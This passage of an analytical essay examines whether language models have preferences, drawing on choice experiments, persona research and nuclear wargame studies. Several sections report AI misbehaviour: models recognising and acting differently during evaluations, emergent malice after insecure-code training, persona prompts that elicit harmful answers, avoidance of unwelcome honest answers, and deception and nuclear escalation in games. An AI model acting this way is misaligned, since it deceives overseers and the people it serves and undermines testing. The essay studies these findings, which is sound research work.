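
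All of these are stated preferences. The model answers with a letter or a sentence, and its answer has no consequences. If a preference is a disposition to choose, the evidence so far shows a disposition to choose in words, and a critic can fairly ask whether the model would choose the same way if its choices had consequences.

### Twenty models that had to do what they chose

Wang and colleagues took up that question in August 2026. They ran three experiments on 20 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which also appeared in Payne's crisis games. In each experiment, the model named its choice on the first line and then had to carry it out.

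The first experiment, on tedium, let a model choose between a task and the same task at twice the length. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Most lists ranged from 5 items versus 10 up to 80 versus 160, with 900 trials for each model. The models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the tedious and creative outputs would have been equally long, so a wish to save tokens would not produce the difference.

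The difference was also larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that do not reason first, it was 0.58, which could be due to chance in so small a group.

Tedium may not be the whole explanation. Of the six tasks, only the three tedious ones have right answers. A tendency to avoid mistakes would therefore also lead a model to choose the shorter list of temperatures, but it would not lead the model to choose fewer metaphors. To test this, researchers would need dull tasks that are impossible to get wrong, or interesting tasks with clear right answers.

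*Social Priors* (2026), which borrows the design, calls tedium the largest known preference in this line of research. Unlike a forced choice, it also lets the model decline both tasks. Someone who picks sorting over unit conversion may dislike both, and the option to do neither sets a zero point on the preference scale.

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues used 180 real questions from the website Quora, 20 from each of nine categories, and added 20 "leisure" questions of their own. To make these, they let models write essays on any subject. The essays were strikingly alike. Another model labelled 336 of 400 "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. A model then wrote a casual question that might have prompted each essay. For example, an essay about fungi led to a question about why scientists were only now discovering so much about them.

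Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low for all 20 models. The gap between a model's highest- and lowest-ranked categories was typically more than 600 points.

"Leisure" is a loose term here, because a model that answers a question about fungi is still answering a question. The result is still useful to the dispositional view, because what models wrote about when given no topic predicted what they chose when topics were provided. But the models may have been responding to style, since a model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others. Wang and colleagues told the writing model to imitate real users, with casual grammar and odd capitals, but this may not have removed every stylistic feature that models favour.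 Repeating the test with leisure questions written by people would settle whether style explains the result.

They then looked at which features of a question mattered, using 514 questions and 15 features. Each model labelled the questions itself, and the analysis estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The largest effects were:

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical question |
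|---|---|---|
| Explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |
| Honest answer likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| A good answer could help a great deal | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |

Wang and colleagues call the second of these covert sycophancy. Older models flattered their users, and newer ones, on this account, avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. All 20 models showed the avoidance, but the name implies a motive that the data don't establish. The models also favoured questions with a distressed tone, which does not suggest a general reluctance to deal with unhappy people. They agreed only moderately about which questions had unwelcome answers, so each model was partly avoiding a different set.

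The last experiment used GDPval, a collection of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical work. They avoided real estate, and to a lesser extent retail and finance. Wang and colleagues think training objectives leave many of these tastes unexplained, including the aversion to real estate.

For a typical pair of models, the correlation between their rankings of question categories was 0.79, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For industries it was 0.53, and a few pairs showed no agreement. The models diverged further when Wang and colleagues gave them free time with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

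### When the favourite option is "the first one"

The most awkward results for this view concern the order in which the options appear. In the GDPval experiment, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks were 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the second option. Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second with Quora questions and the first with work tasks. Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on average, roughly 100 points in both experiments, compared with 230 and 417 for those that do not.

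Taken literally, the simplest account defines a preference for A as a disposition to choose A, so Llama's reliable disposition to choose whatever comes first counts as a preference too. Interpretationism handles this case better because, on that view, a model has whichever set of beliefs and desires would predict its behaviour most widely. A desire for the first option predicts answers to two-option questions and little else. A dislike of obscenity might also predict how a model handles a request that comes with no alternative, although that would need checking.

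Researchers disagree about what the bias means. Mazeika and colleagues treat it as a way of expressing indifference, reasoning that a model with no preference still has to answer, so it always says "A". They average over both orders, which turns such cases into a 50–50 split and makes the utilities fit the remaining choices better. Wang and colleagues also remove the bias from their scores, by adding a term for position to the Bradley-Terry formula. But they leave the bias in when they count cycles, because they regard a model whose ranking depends on the order of the options as incoherent, whatever the reason.

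Whether to include models with strong position biases affects the conclusions. Across all 20 models, more capable models had clearly fewer cycles among the Quora questions (a correlation of −0.67), and the correlation was still −0.60 without the biased models. For work tasks, however, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. So there is decent evidence that coherence increases with capability for the questions, but little for work tasks.

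### Is the choice the preference, or only evidence of it?

Daniel Hausman would reject the basic premise that a consistent pattern of choice is a preference. He thinks a preference is an evaluation that compares two things in light of everything the chooser cares about. Evaluations help cause choices, so they can't be the same thing as choices. If preferring short lists were just being disposed to choose them, then "it chose the short list because it prefers short lists" would explain nothing, because it would only mean that the model chose the short list because it is disposed to choose short lists. We also prefer some things that we never get to choose, such as good weather for a wedding.

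Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether models produce sentences for the kinds of reasons people have in conversation, or only produce output. People ask questions, for example, because they want to know something and believe that the other person may be able to tell them.

Interpretationists have a fairly good reply to the charge that their view is empty. Inferring a preference from one choice and then using it to explain that same choice is worthless, but we learn something new when a single ranking accounts for thousands of choices and predicts others that weren't used to fit it. The wedding example is even easier to answer, since someone who prefers sunshine would choose it if they could.

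The reply leaves out what causes the choices. Imagine a table that lists an answer to every possible question, filled in so that all the answers fit one ranking. It would pass every behavioural test, yet most of us would hesitate to say that it prefers anything. An interpretationist can accept that the table has preferences, or add a requirement about how a system produces its choices. The second option fits our intuition about the table better, but it gives up the claim that only behaviour matters. Whether a model has preferences would then depend partly on what happens inside it.

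Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, credits models with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets researchers keep working while that question remains unsettled. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that quasi-desires are defined exactly as interpretationists define desires, but without the claim that this is what desires really are. Hausman could agree that a model quasi-desires short lists. Every experiment described above measures quasi-desires at most, so researchers lose nothing by using the term.

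*AI and World Models* (2026) rejects even this way of talking, and denies that a model believes or prefers anything. It describes the intentional stance as a human instinct that is wrongly triggered by anything able to hold a conversation. The instinct is certainly unreliable, which is a reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes. But whether a prediction about held-out choices is correct does not depend on anyone's impressions.

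### What this implies for strategic personas

Proponents of the dispositional view argue that if two models receive the same prompt and play differently, the prompt can't explain their different strategic personas, so something in the models must. The prisoner's dilemma tournaments come closest to this case because every model received the same instructions. In the shortest matches, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always defected and GPT-4o mini nearly always cooperated.

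The two models ran at different temperatures, but that is unlikely to explain the contrast. In a single choice between two tokens, raising the temperature brings their probabilities closer to even and lowering it pushes them further apart, but neither changes which token is more likely. The models also faced somewhat different histories of play, though hardly different enough to produce so wide a gap.

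This pattern is a disposition, and it belongs to the model at least in the sense that swapping the model changes it. But it is a disposition to make certain moves, whereas a preference ranks outcomes. The prompt told both models to maximise their total score. GPT-4o mini may have put some value on mutual cooperation for its own sake, or it may have wanted the points and misjudged how to get them. An interpretationist would choose whichever explanation better predicts its behaviour elsewhere, for example in a game where cooperating clearly lowers the model's score and the model has shown that it can calculate this.

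The same uncertainty affects GPT-5.2's restraint in the crises. The model tended to underestimate its opponents, so some of that restraint may reflect a mistaken forecast rather than a dislike of escalation. Payne recorded both forecasts and choices, so someone could try to separate the two influences as Yamin and colleagues did for medical decisions, but the answer would be rough because each model played so few games.

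Smolin and Wilder give another reason to compare whole games rather than turns. They had models reason about a case several times, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. In the crisis games, a model that began by describing itself as patient may have stayed patient partly because that description was now in its prompt. Twenty consistent turns in one game could therefore result from one randomly sampled early statement, so only consistency across separate games is evidence of a preference in the model.

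## The view that the preferences belong to a character the model plays

Even if a model's choices were perfectly consistent across games, they might express the preferences of a character it plays rather than its own. An actor who plays Macbeth for forty nights commits the same murder every night, and the audience learns what Macbeth wants but nothing about what the actor wants. On the role-play account, the same is true of a model that leads State Beta through a simulated nuclear crisis. Its training text contains many presidents, generals and villains, and when a prompt describes a national leader, the model writes what such a leader would plausibly do.

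### Role play without an actor

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) sets out this account for base models. If a text begins by describing a character, the likely continuation is what someone fitting that description would say. The rest of the conversation then adds to the description or overrides it, so a user can get a chatbot to play a role its developers never intended.

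This view explains some of the stranger things chatbots have written. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. Stories about machines that turn on people to protect themselves are common, so when a user seems to threaten a chatbot, the model may well continue the conversation as one of those stories. Stories about standoffs between nuclear powers are equally familiar, and the leaders in them rarely back down quietly and early, so a model playing a leader in a war game may not either.

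Unlike an actor, who studies a part in advance, a model does not commit to one. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier replies, because it never settled on one.

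A plan in a crisis game could be like that object. Suppose a model writes on turn 18 that its earlier restraint was a trap. It may have been preparing the trap all along, or it may have come up with the trap on turn 18 because it fits the record. Rerunning that turn many times would help to separate the two. If the explanation kept changing, there was probably no plan. (A plan that the model had written down earlier, and could still read, would be different, because later text would have to fit it.)

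Shanahan and colleagues also argue that the simulator underlying the characters has no beliefs, goals or preferences, so it is role play "all the way down". In their view, a user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has only brought out another character. But they limit the argument to base models and accept that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down after fine-tuning. All three models in the crisis games had been through post-training, so the account needs extending before it applies to them.

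### The assistant character

Marks and colleagues extend this view in their persona selection model. They argue that a language model still plays characters after post-training, but that post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On this account, the personality people attribute to Claude or ChatGPT belongs to the Assistant character.

The best evidence comes from odd side effects of training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people, although the code examples expressed no such wish. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. Their account also predicts that the side effect should disappear if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, since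 writing it on request implies no malice, and researchers have found that it does. This result is hard to explain if training only strengthens particular outputs, because the code was essentially the same in both cases.

Some apparent goals look borrowed from fiction. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening words of a private thought about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI. Its post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

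The Assistant character often persists when a prompt assigns a different role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost. In professional roles, the models typically took on the job but still described themselves as AI systems. When Qwen 3 32B was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it named the company that developed it.

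In other circumstances, models drift from the character. Lu and her co-authors simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three models and used the models' internal activity to measure how close each stayed to its default character. All three stayed close to it in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. When prompts told the models to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the questions alone. Lu and her co-authors conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

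Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain both results by distinguishing shallow roles from deeper personas. An assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, but a model drawn more thoroughly into the character does not. In the first case, the character shapes how the model speaks, while the Assistant persona still determines what it does. The leader of State Beta could be either a shallow role or a deeper persona, and the model's dialogue might sound the same in both cases.

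### Three possible owners

A model's choice in a crisis game could express the preferences of the leader described in the prompt, the Assistant playing that leader, or the network, meaning the trained parameters that produce every character. Each possibility implies a different pattern of choices when the role changes.

If the preferences belong to the leader the model plays, changing the leader should change the preferences, and different models should play the same leader similarly. At least one preference in the games, the aim of winning, does seem to belong to the leader. When Payne had a model play against a copy of itself, each side tried to take territory from the other. It makes little sense to say that the same network wanted both State Alpha and State Beta to win.

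The models' styles are harder to explain this way. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models played the same part, an adviser to a nuclear power whose rival had no nuclear weapons, and chose the last move of the game. In one version the adviser's side was already winning comfortably, so a nuclear strike was unnecessary. GPT-5.2 still launched one in all 30 English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 percent of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

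A defender of role play can rightly answer that two actors will play Hamlet differently from the same script, but the difference then comes from the actors. Opus launched in 90 percent of runs when its side would otherwise lose. It had evidently adopted the adviser's aim of winning, but it also showed a reluctance that did not come from the prompt, which never mentioned morality or civilians.

If that reluctance belongs to the Assistant, it should survive a change of leader but disappear when another deep persona replaces the Assistant. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this sort in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to complete, first as the default Assistant and then under prompts for other personas, and fitted utilities to the choices. The utilities of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.15 with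 the Assistant's. The two rankings were therefore nearly unrelated, though not reversed, so the Assistant's preferences did not carry over to that persona.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for a preference common to all the personas and found no clear sign of one, although the personas seem to represent their preferences in partly the same way. Most of the personas came from prompts, and limited work with fine-tuned characters gave mixed results, so the findings might differ for deeper changes of character.

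The same test would help explain Claude's refusal to choose all-out nuclear war. Researchers could have the model play a different leader, then use fine-tuning to replace the Assistant with another character, and finally try the base model. If the refusal persisted with a different leader but not in the other two tests, that would suggest it belongs to the Assistant. If the base model also refused, that would suggest the refusal came from human writing about leaders.

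However, the Assistant may not be the same character in every language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was winning comfortably and was told to reason in English, it launched a nuclear strike in 93 percent of runs. When it was given the same English prompt but told to reason in Japanese, it launched one in 37 percent. If the Assistant has a settled aversion to nuclear strikes, the language it reasons in should not matter this much.

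The remaining possibility is that the network itself has preferences. If so, they should show up even in text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues found something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote a message in which a user offers the model one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, stopped just before the result, and had the model continue the user's message. When heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, the model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The effect appeared across 50 versions of the test, with heads and tails swapped in half of them, while the base model was usually close to even between the two.

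Marks and colleagues offer three readings. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own. It may have learned to write stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may simply carry over to other characters, including the user. The poisoning example also has a simpler possible explanation, that post-training made the model avoid any text leading towards a harmful request. Repeating the test with two harmless tasks, one of which the model reliably prefers, would show whether the effect extends beyond avoiding harm.

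Outside a conversation, the network usually shows no sign of wanting anything. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, the model continued the text as though the request were part of a computer file. A network with strong aims of its own would presumably pursue them in that kind of text too.

They also describe a case in which the preference belongs to none of the characters. A model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored, even though none of the characters cares about engagement. Similarly, a model could shift from restraint to attack near a deadline because the situation prompts it to play a different kind of leader. A critic who examined each character separately would miss the pattern of switching.

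Philosophers also disagree about how long the owner of a preference lasts. Chalmers attributes quasi-desires to an owner that lasts for a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin take that kind of view seriously, but they also consider a persona that is the same individual in every conversation where the model adopts it. If owners last for only one conversation, no preference passes from one crisis game to the next, and a recurring style means the model keeps producing similar players. Which view is right hardly matters for predicting the next game, but it would matter a good deal for whether a model can keep a promise or have lasting interests.

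### Does the model know it is a game?

Models can often tell when a situation is artificial, as an actor knows that a stage knife is blunt. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often identified their precise purpose. The crisis games would be easy to recognise as artificial, since the countries are called State Alpha and State Beta and their governments choose from a list of 30 moves.

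A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" from prompts announcing an AI evaluator. The pattern also partly separated real users' messages from questions in an honesty test. Given a random one of each, it ranked them correctly more than 70 percent of the time at the best point in each model. Yet another model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of the 3,000 honesty-test responses it read from each model.

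The internal pattern may partly reflect exam-like writing, since test questions are written differently from ordinary messages. But Heidari and colleagues showed that strengthening the test-like side of the pattern made some models more likely to mention being tested, which suggests that it is related to the idea of a test. The pattern was already present in the base versions of Olmo 3 and became clearer after supervised fine-tuning. Olmo's midtraining data included instructions and assistant-like text, so ordinary human writing may not have been enough to produce the pattern in the base versions.

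Other models mention their suspicions far more often. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum commentary, identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and researchers have shown that it can. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a team trained a model on documents saying that the model adds a certain kind of label to its code only during evaluations. The model then added the labels when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Because the team trained this habit deliberately, the experiment shows that models are capable of such behaviour but not how often it arises without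 such training.

For the crisis games, the difficulty is easy to express in the terms used earlier for beliefs and preferences. Let G be the value to the model of winning by launching, H the harm of a real nuclear strike, and q the probability, in the model's estimate, that the strike is real. A model that weighs the two will launch when

G > q × H

If q is one in a million, the model will launch even if it regards a real strike as 900,000 times as bad as losing the game. Launching in an obvious game is therefore compatible with an extremely strong aversion to nuclear war, and may be no better evidence of the model's real preferences than bankrupting a friend at Monopoly is of a person's.

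Restraint in an obvious game is more puzzling. Claude Opus 4.6's prompt described the exercise as an academic simulation, and when the two sides were level, launching would have guaranteed a win. The model still held back in all 30 English runs. With q close to zero, the harm of a real strike can't easily explain this. Perhaps the adviser it was playing would have cared about the victims, the Assistant avoids mass killing even in fiction, or the model suspected that the game was a test of its character.

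That last possibility makes it hard to correct for awareness. Compared with how it would act if it treated the scenario as real, a model may be more violent if it treats it as a game and less violent if it treats it as a safety test. A nuclear crisis game could prompt both interpretations, and nobody can say in advance which has the larger effect. Researchers could keep the decision and its stakes the same and vary only the signs that the decision is real. If a model's choices barely changed, its play in the game would be much better evidence about its conduct elsewhere.

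### When the part is all there is

One reply accepts nearly all of the role-play account but argues that a model differs from an actor. We discount an actor's lines because the actor has preferences off stage that we can compare with the character's. If there is nothing to a model beyond the characters it plays, it has no separate preferences to compare with theirs, so calling its behaviour a performance gives us no reason to discount it. "The model's preferences" then refers either to nothing or to the preferences of the character it nearly always plays.

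The second reading is more useful. The Assistant answers the questions, writes the code and increasingly acts through other software, so its preferences are the ones that affect people. Shanahan and colleagues concede much of this when they point out that if a chatbot tricks a user into sending real money, the user will find little comfort in learning that it was only playing a role.

This reply supports talking about Claude's preferences when the Assistant is present, as when Claude is editing a spreadsheet, but it is less convincing after Claude has spent twenty turns as the leader of a nuclear power. Lu and colleagues could measure how far their models had moved from the Assistant because the models' parameters are public. The three models in the crisis games are closed, so outside researchers would have to look for indirect signs, such as whether the leader still refuses what the Assistant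 refuses. *Incoherent Values?* reasonably suggests that for character to count as more than role play, its values should remain stable across situations and over time.

Another reply is that if a model plays in the same style in different roles, the style can't come from the role. GPT-5.2, which played in both nuclear games, may be an example. It escalated when Payne gave it a deadline, and it launched in every English run of the later game, in which it always had to choose the final move. The roles and rules were different, so something about the model may make it strike when no further turns remain. But the rival in the later game could not retaliate, which is another reason to launch, and there was no version with further turns for comparison.

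Claude's limit carried over less well. Claude Sonnet 4 never chose all-out nuclear war when it played a national leader, but its successor, Sonnet 4.6, launched in 93 percent of English runs when it played an adviser and the sides were evenly matched. The change of version may explain the difference, or the limit may have depended on the role. Running the same version of Claude in both games would be an easy way to find out.

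## The view that the set-up produces the behaviour

Payne describes the models' deception as spontaneous, meaning he didn't ask for it. The appendices to his paper reproduce much of what the models read during the games, and a sceptic reading them will find a likely source for a good deal of what the models wrote and did.

On this sceptical view, the models' behaviour in the games mostly reflects their instructions. Payne gave the models a leader with a temperament, a crisis in which retreat looked ruinous, a list of moves that included ten nuclear ones, and a scoring rule under which the more violent move gained ground. Any model that follows instructions well would then play roughly as these three did, whatever it or its Assistant character might prefer. If so, rewriting the instructions should change the behaviour a great deal.

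### The leaders and the crises

President Alpha is young and Harvard-educated, his traits include "cautious" and "deliberative", and one of his main concerns is avoiding war. Premier Beta rose from humble origins and is "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic, pragmatic, ambitious". Payne gives Beta a high tolerance for risk and a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". In the history podcast *Do AIs Use Nukes 95% of the Time?*, Campo identifies the pair as Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Payne says he drew on the early Cold War.

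Gemini's reputation as a madman comes partly from the profile it was given for Premier Beta. Payne illustrates that reputation with a quotation in which Gemini calls its "intuitive with bravado" style a tool that it uses intentionally. Gemini took the phrase from the profile and used it on turn 1, before it had done anything unpredictable. Another quotation in the same group, about an "unpredictable reputation" that would keep the opponent guessing, comes from Claude, which was playing Beta against a copy of itself, also on turn 1. The profile Claude had just read describes a leader who "keeps adversaries guessing". Payne acknowledges in a footnote that the briefing called Beta unpredictable.

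Some of this talk arose from accidents instead. Gemini, playing Alpha, wrote about exploiting a "madman" image after an accident, in a run that Payne seems not to have counted. GPT-5.2, also playing Alpha, wrote after its own accident that Beta might now think it willing to "escalate unpredictably". That remark is hard to reconcile with Payne's count, in which GPT-5.2 never treats unpredictability as a strategy, unless he searched only for particular words. The count also combines turns played as Alpha and as Beta, so Gemini's lead over Claude might partly reflect how many turns each played as Beta.

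The models' opinions of one another can also come from the briefings. Alpha's intelligence report describes Beta's leader as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and "dangerously high" in risk tolerance. GPT-5.2 attributed "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance" to Gemini, and cited the leadership profile as its source. Payne writes that such assessments "emerged organically", but GPT-5.2 could have written this one about any model playing Beta.

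In all seven crises, losing has severe consequences. In the alliance scenario, allies will defect if the leader backs down. In the two scenarios about a shift in world power, a declining power that backs down invites challenges everywhere. The race for minerals is "winner takes all". In the regime survival scenario, defeat means prison or execution for the leaders, and the text given to the models includes the line "all options must be considered". In the first-strike scenario, the side that hesitates faces annihilation, and "success requires decisive nuclear action".

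No scenario describes anything a leader could gain by compromising. Payne suggests that training may explain why the models never made a concession, but the scenarios also describe conceding, in one form or another, as a disaster.

Campo thinks the first-strike text amounts to baiting the models, and that the scenarios explain the nuclear use much better than the models do. He points out that the dangers Payne described were far greater than those Washington faced even in the Cuban missile crisis. Payne didn't give the same text to human players, so we can't check how unusual the models' response was.

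Payne also told the models what to think about. In the reflection phase he asked them how credible the opponent was, how well the opponent judged their own credibility, and how well they reasoned about their own reasoning. So his finding that the models reasoned about their opponents' beliefs and assessed their own abilities is partly a result of his asking them to. He left them more freedom over deception. Asking for a signal as well as an action made deception possible, but his instructions didn't determine how often a model would mislead or in which direction, so the differences between models in those respects are still a finding.

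The prompts may have told the models even more than the printed appendices show. In every game about a shift in power, the models talked about closing windows of opportunity, which Payne counts as support for a theory of international relations. Claude gave a simpler reason, writing that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The scenario text Payne prints does not contain that phrase, so the models evidently received further instructions, perhaps along with the aggressor's role.

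### What the scoring rewards

Let *a* and *b* be the values of the two players' actions on a turn. Leaving aside the special rules, the first player's gain in territory is proportional to

*a* − *b*

and the second player loses the same amount. Whatever *b* is, a higher *a* brings more territory. And because one side's gain is the other's loss, two players who both hold back gain exactly as much as two who both use nuclear weapons, which is nothing. Payne compares the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but his own scoring lacks that game's reward for joint restraint.

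Some of the special rules also reward escalation. A nuclear attack on conventional forces brings an extra advantage. The gravest threats earn little until either player has carried out a tactical nuclear strike. Even an accident usually helps the player who has it, at least in territory, because it escalates that player's action. Judging by Payne's figures, the side that launched strategic nuclear war won in all three games that reached it.

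Escalation has drawbacks too, because nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces and two simultaneous all-out attacks end the game in mutual destruction. But a lead of 5 points also ends the game, so a player who is escalating successfully may never have to fight with weakened forces.

Payne hid the numerical values, which weakened the incentive but did not remove it. The models could see who held more territory and what both sides had done on earlier turns, so they could learn that the more violent move tended to gain territory.

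Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though. A player that cared only about territory would be drawn to strategic nuclear war early on, since it has the highest value and the software never discounts it. The models deliberately chose it only once, and their average actions had at most a fifth of its value. Either the models themselves or the more cautious parts of the prompt, such as Alpha's doctrine of "escalation control", kept them far below what the scoring favoured.

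The headline figure of nuclear use in 95 percent of games also depends on how long the games were. Together, the players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 5 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 80 percent of games would contain at least one. Payne lists 28 actions at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, which is 4 percent of all choices. Even if every final move had also been at that level, the share would be only 11 percent. It is therefore fair to say both that nearly every game went nuclear and that the models rarely chose nuclear weapons.

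### Payne's replies

Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War framing steered the models, and he offers three replies. One is that a recognisable setting lets a model draw on what it has learned about nuclear crises. That is reasonable, but a familiar setting can also lead a model to ignore events in the game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report that France invaded Russia in 1812 in every one of their Napoleonic wargames, regardless of earlier events.

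Payne also replies that every model played both sides, and that their styles persisted on either side. He gives no figures by side to support this, and one of his counts suggests that the side mattered. Of the 46 accidents, 34 happened to Alpha and 12 to Beta. Payne attributes this to Alpha, the designated aggressor in every game, choosing nuclear-level actions more often. If the two sides had run equal risks, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 500.

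Alpha's players may also have had more accidents because they reported a higher risk of miscalculation, which made accidents more likely. Their briefing did call the opponent unpredictable. On either explanation, the side a model played changed what it did or wrote.

This is also a problem for the simplest version of the set-up view. If Payne is right about the accidents, the side with the cautious president made more nuclear moves than the side with the unpredictable premier. In that case, the leaders' personalities must have mattered less than Alpha's role as aggressor, its smaller army and its larger nuclear arsenal.

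Payne has put his code and full results online, so anyone could look into this further. He recorded 90 fields for each turn, including both players' signals, actions and reasons, which is enough to compare each model's play as Alpha with its play as Beta. The comparison would be rough, because each model played few games and switching sides changes the leader, the armed forces and the aggressor's role all at once.

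Payne's best reply is that the same text produced different styles. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played a quiet 40-turn game against itself, while Claude and Gemini reached 850 in a 16-turn game. Identical instructions can't explain that difference. Payne also argues that Cold War cues should have pushed all the models towards careful crisis management. This is less convincing, because his scenarios warn against backing down, and Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the strategic writing in training data also favours coercion.

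Even the best reply leaves open what the difference between the models consists of. Payne says that Gemini took the first-strike scenario literally when it chose all-out war. Claude, playing the same side in another game, noticed that its briefing rated the intelligence as "moderate with significant gaps", and opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. (Gemini's opponent had by then signalled a final nuclear warning three times, so the situations were not identical.)

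Both models were responding to the text, but Gemini gave more weight to the alarming part and Claude to the doubtful part. That difference is real, but how readily a model accepts an alarming claim has more to do with its beliefs than its preferences.

### Games without a stated objective

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their models to escalate, but at first they didn't. The game had two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own agendas and described their moves in their own words. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but didn't go to war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear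 weapons.

They ran each version only a few times, and they say this can't settle where escalation comes from. Unlike Payne's games, their first two versions had no stated goal and let players write their own moves, and either difference could explain the peaceful results. Players in the third version did use nuclear weapons. Assuming they still wrote their own moves, nuclear use doesn't require a menu that lists it as an option, though a menu may still make it more likely.

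Free-form moves create a separate problem because someone has to decide what each move achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a language model judges the moves, its wording determines both what a player attempts and what then becomes true in the game. Matlin lists escalation through this kind of judging as one way such wargames fail. Replacing a menu with free text may therefore only shift the set-up's influence from the list of options to the judge.

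The games also don't divide clearly into those with an objective and those without. Payne writes that his code never made the aim of the game explicit, but the rules of the minerals race did, and the other scenarios strongly implied one. Most of his games fall between Red's explicit objective and the self-chosen agendas of the first two versions.

If a larger experiment confirmed that models escalate only when they have an objective, it would undermine the claim that they come to the game with a preference for escalation. They could still have other preferences, because a general who is ordered to take a province will also fight harder than one who isn't. The result would fit a model that gives a great deal of weight to doing what it is told.

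### Changing the country, the wording and the language

Two larger studies changed parts of the prompt on purpose. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In each escalation scenario, the model chooses what a nuclear-armed state should do from five options, ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries in the role and sometimes added framing sentences, which produced 9,514 prompts across all the scenarios. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

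In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 percent (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in only 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed by more than chance would explain. These differences support Payne's best reply, on a much larger scale than his own tournament.

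The role also mattered. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often in the role of North Korea. This might reflect a stereotype or a sensible judgement about what suits a weak and isolated state, and Jensen and colleagues say they can't tell which from their design.

Their two framing sentences resemble Payne's regime survival scenario. One described a danger to the state's survival, and the other raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. Adding both increased nuclear choices for three of the eight models. Wording like Payne's can therefore push some models towards nuclear options, but it doesn't reliably do so for all of them. Because the two sentences always appeared together, we don't know which one was responsible.

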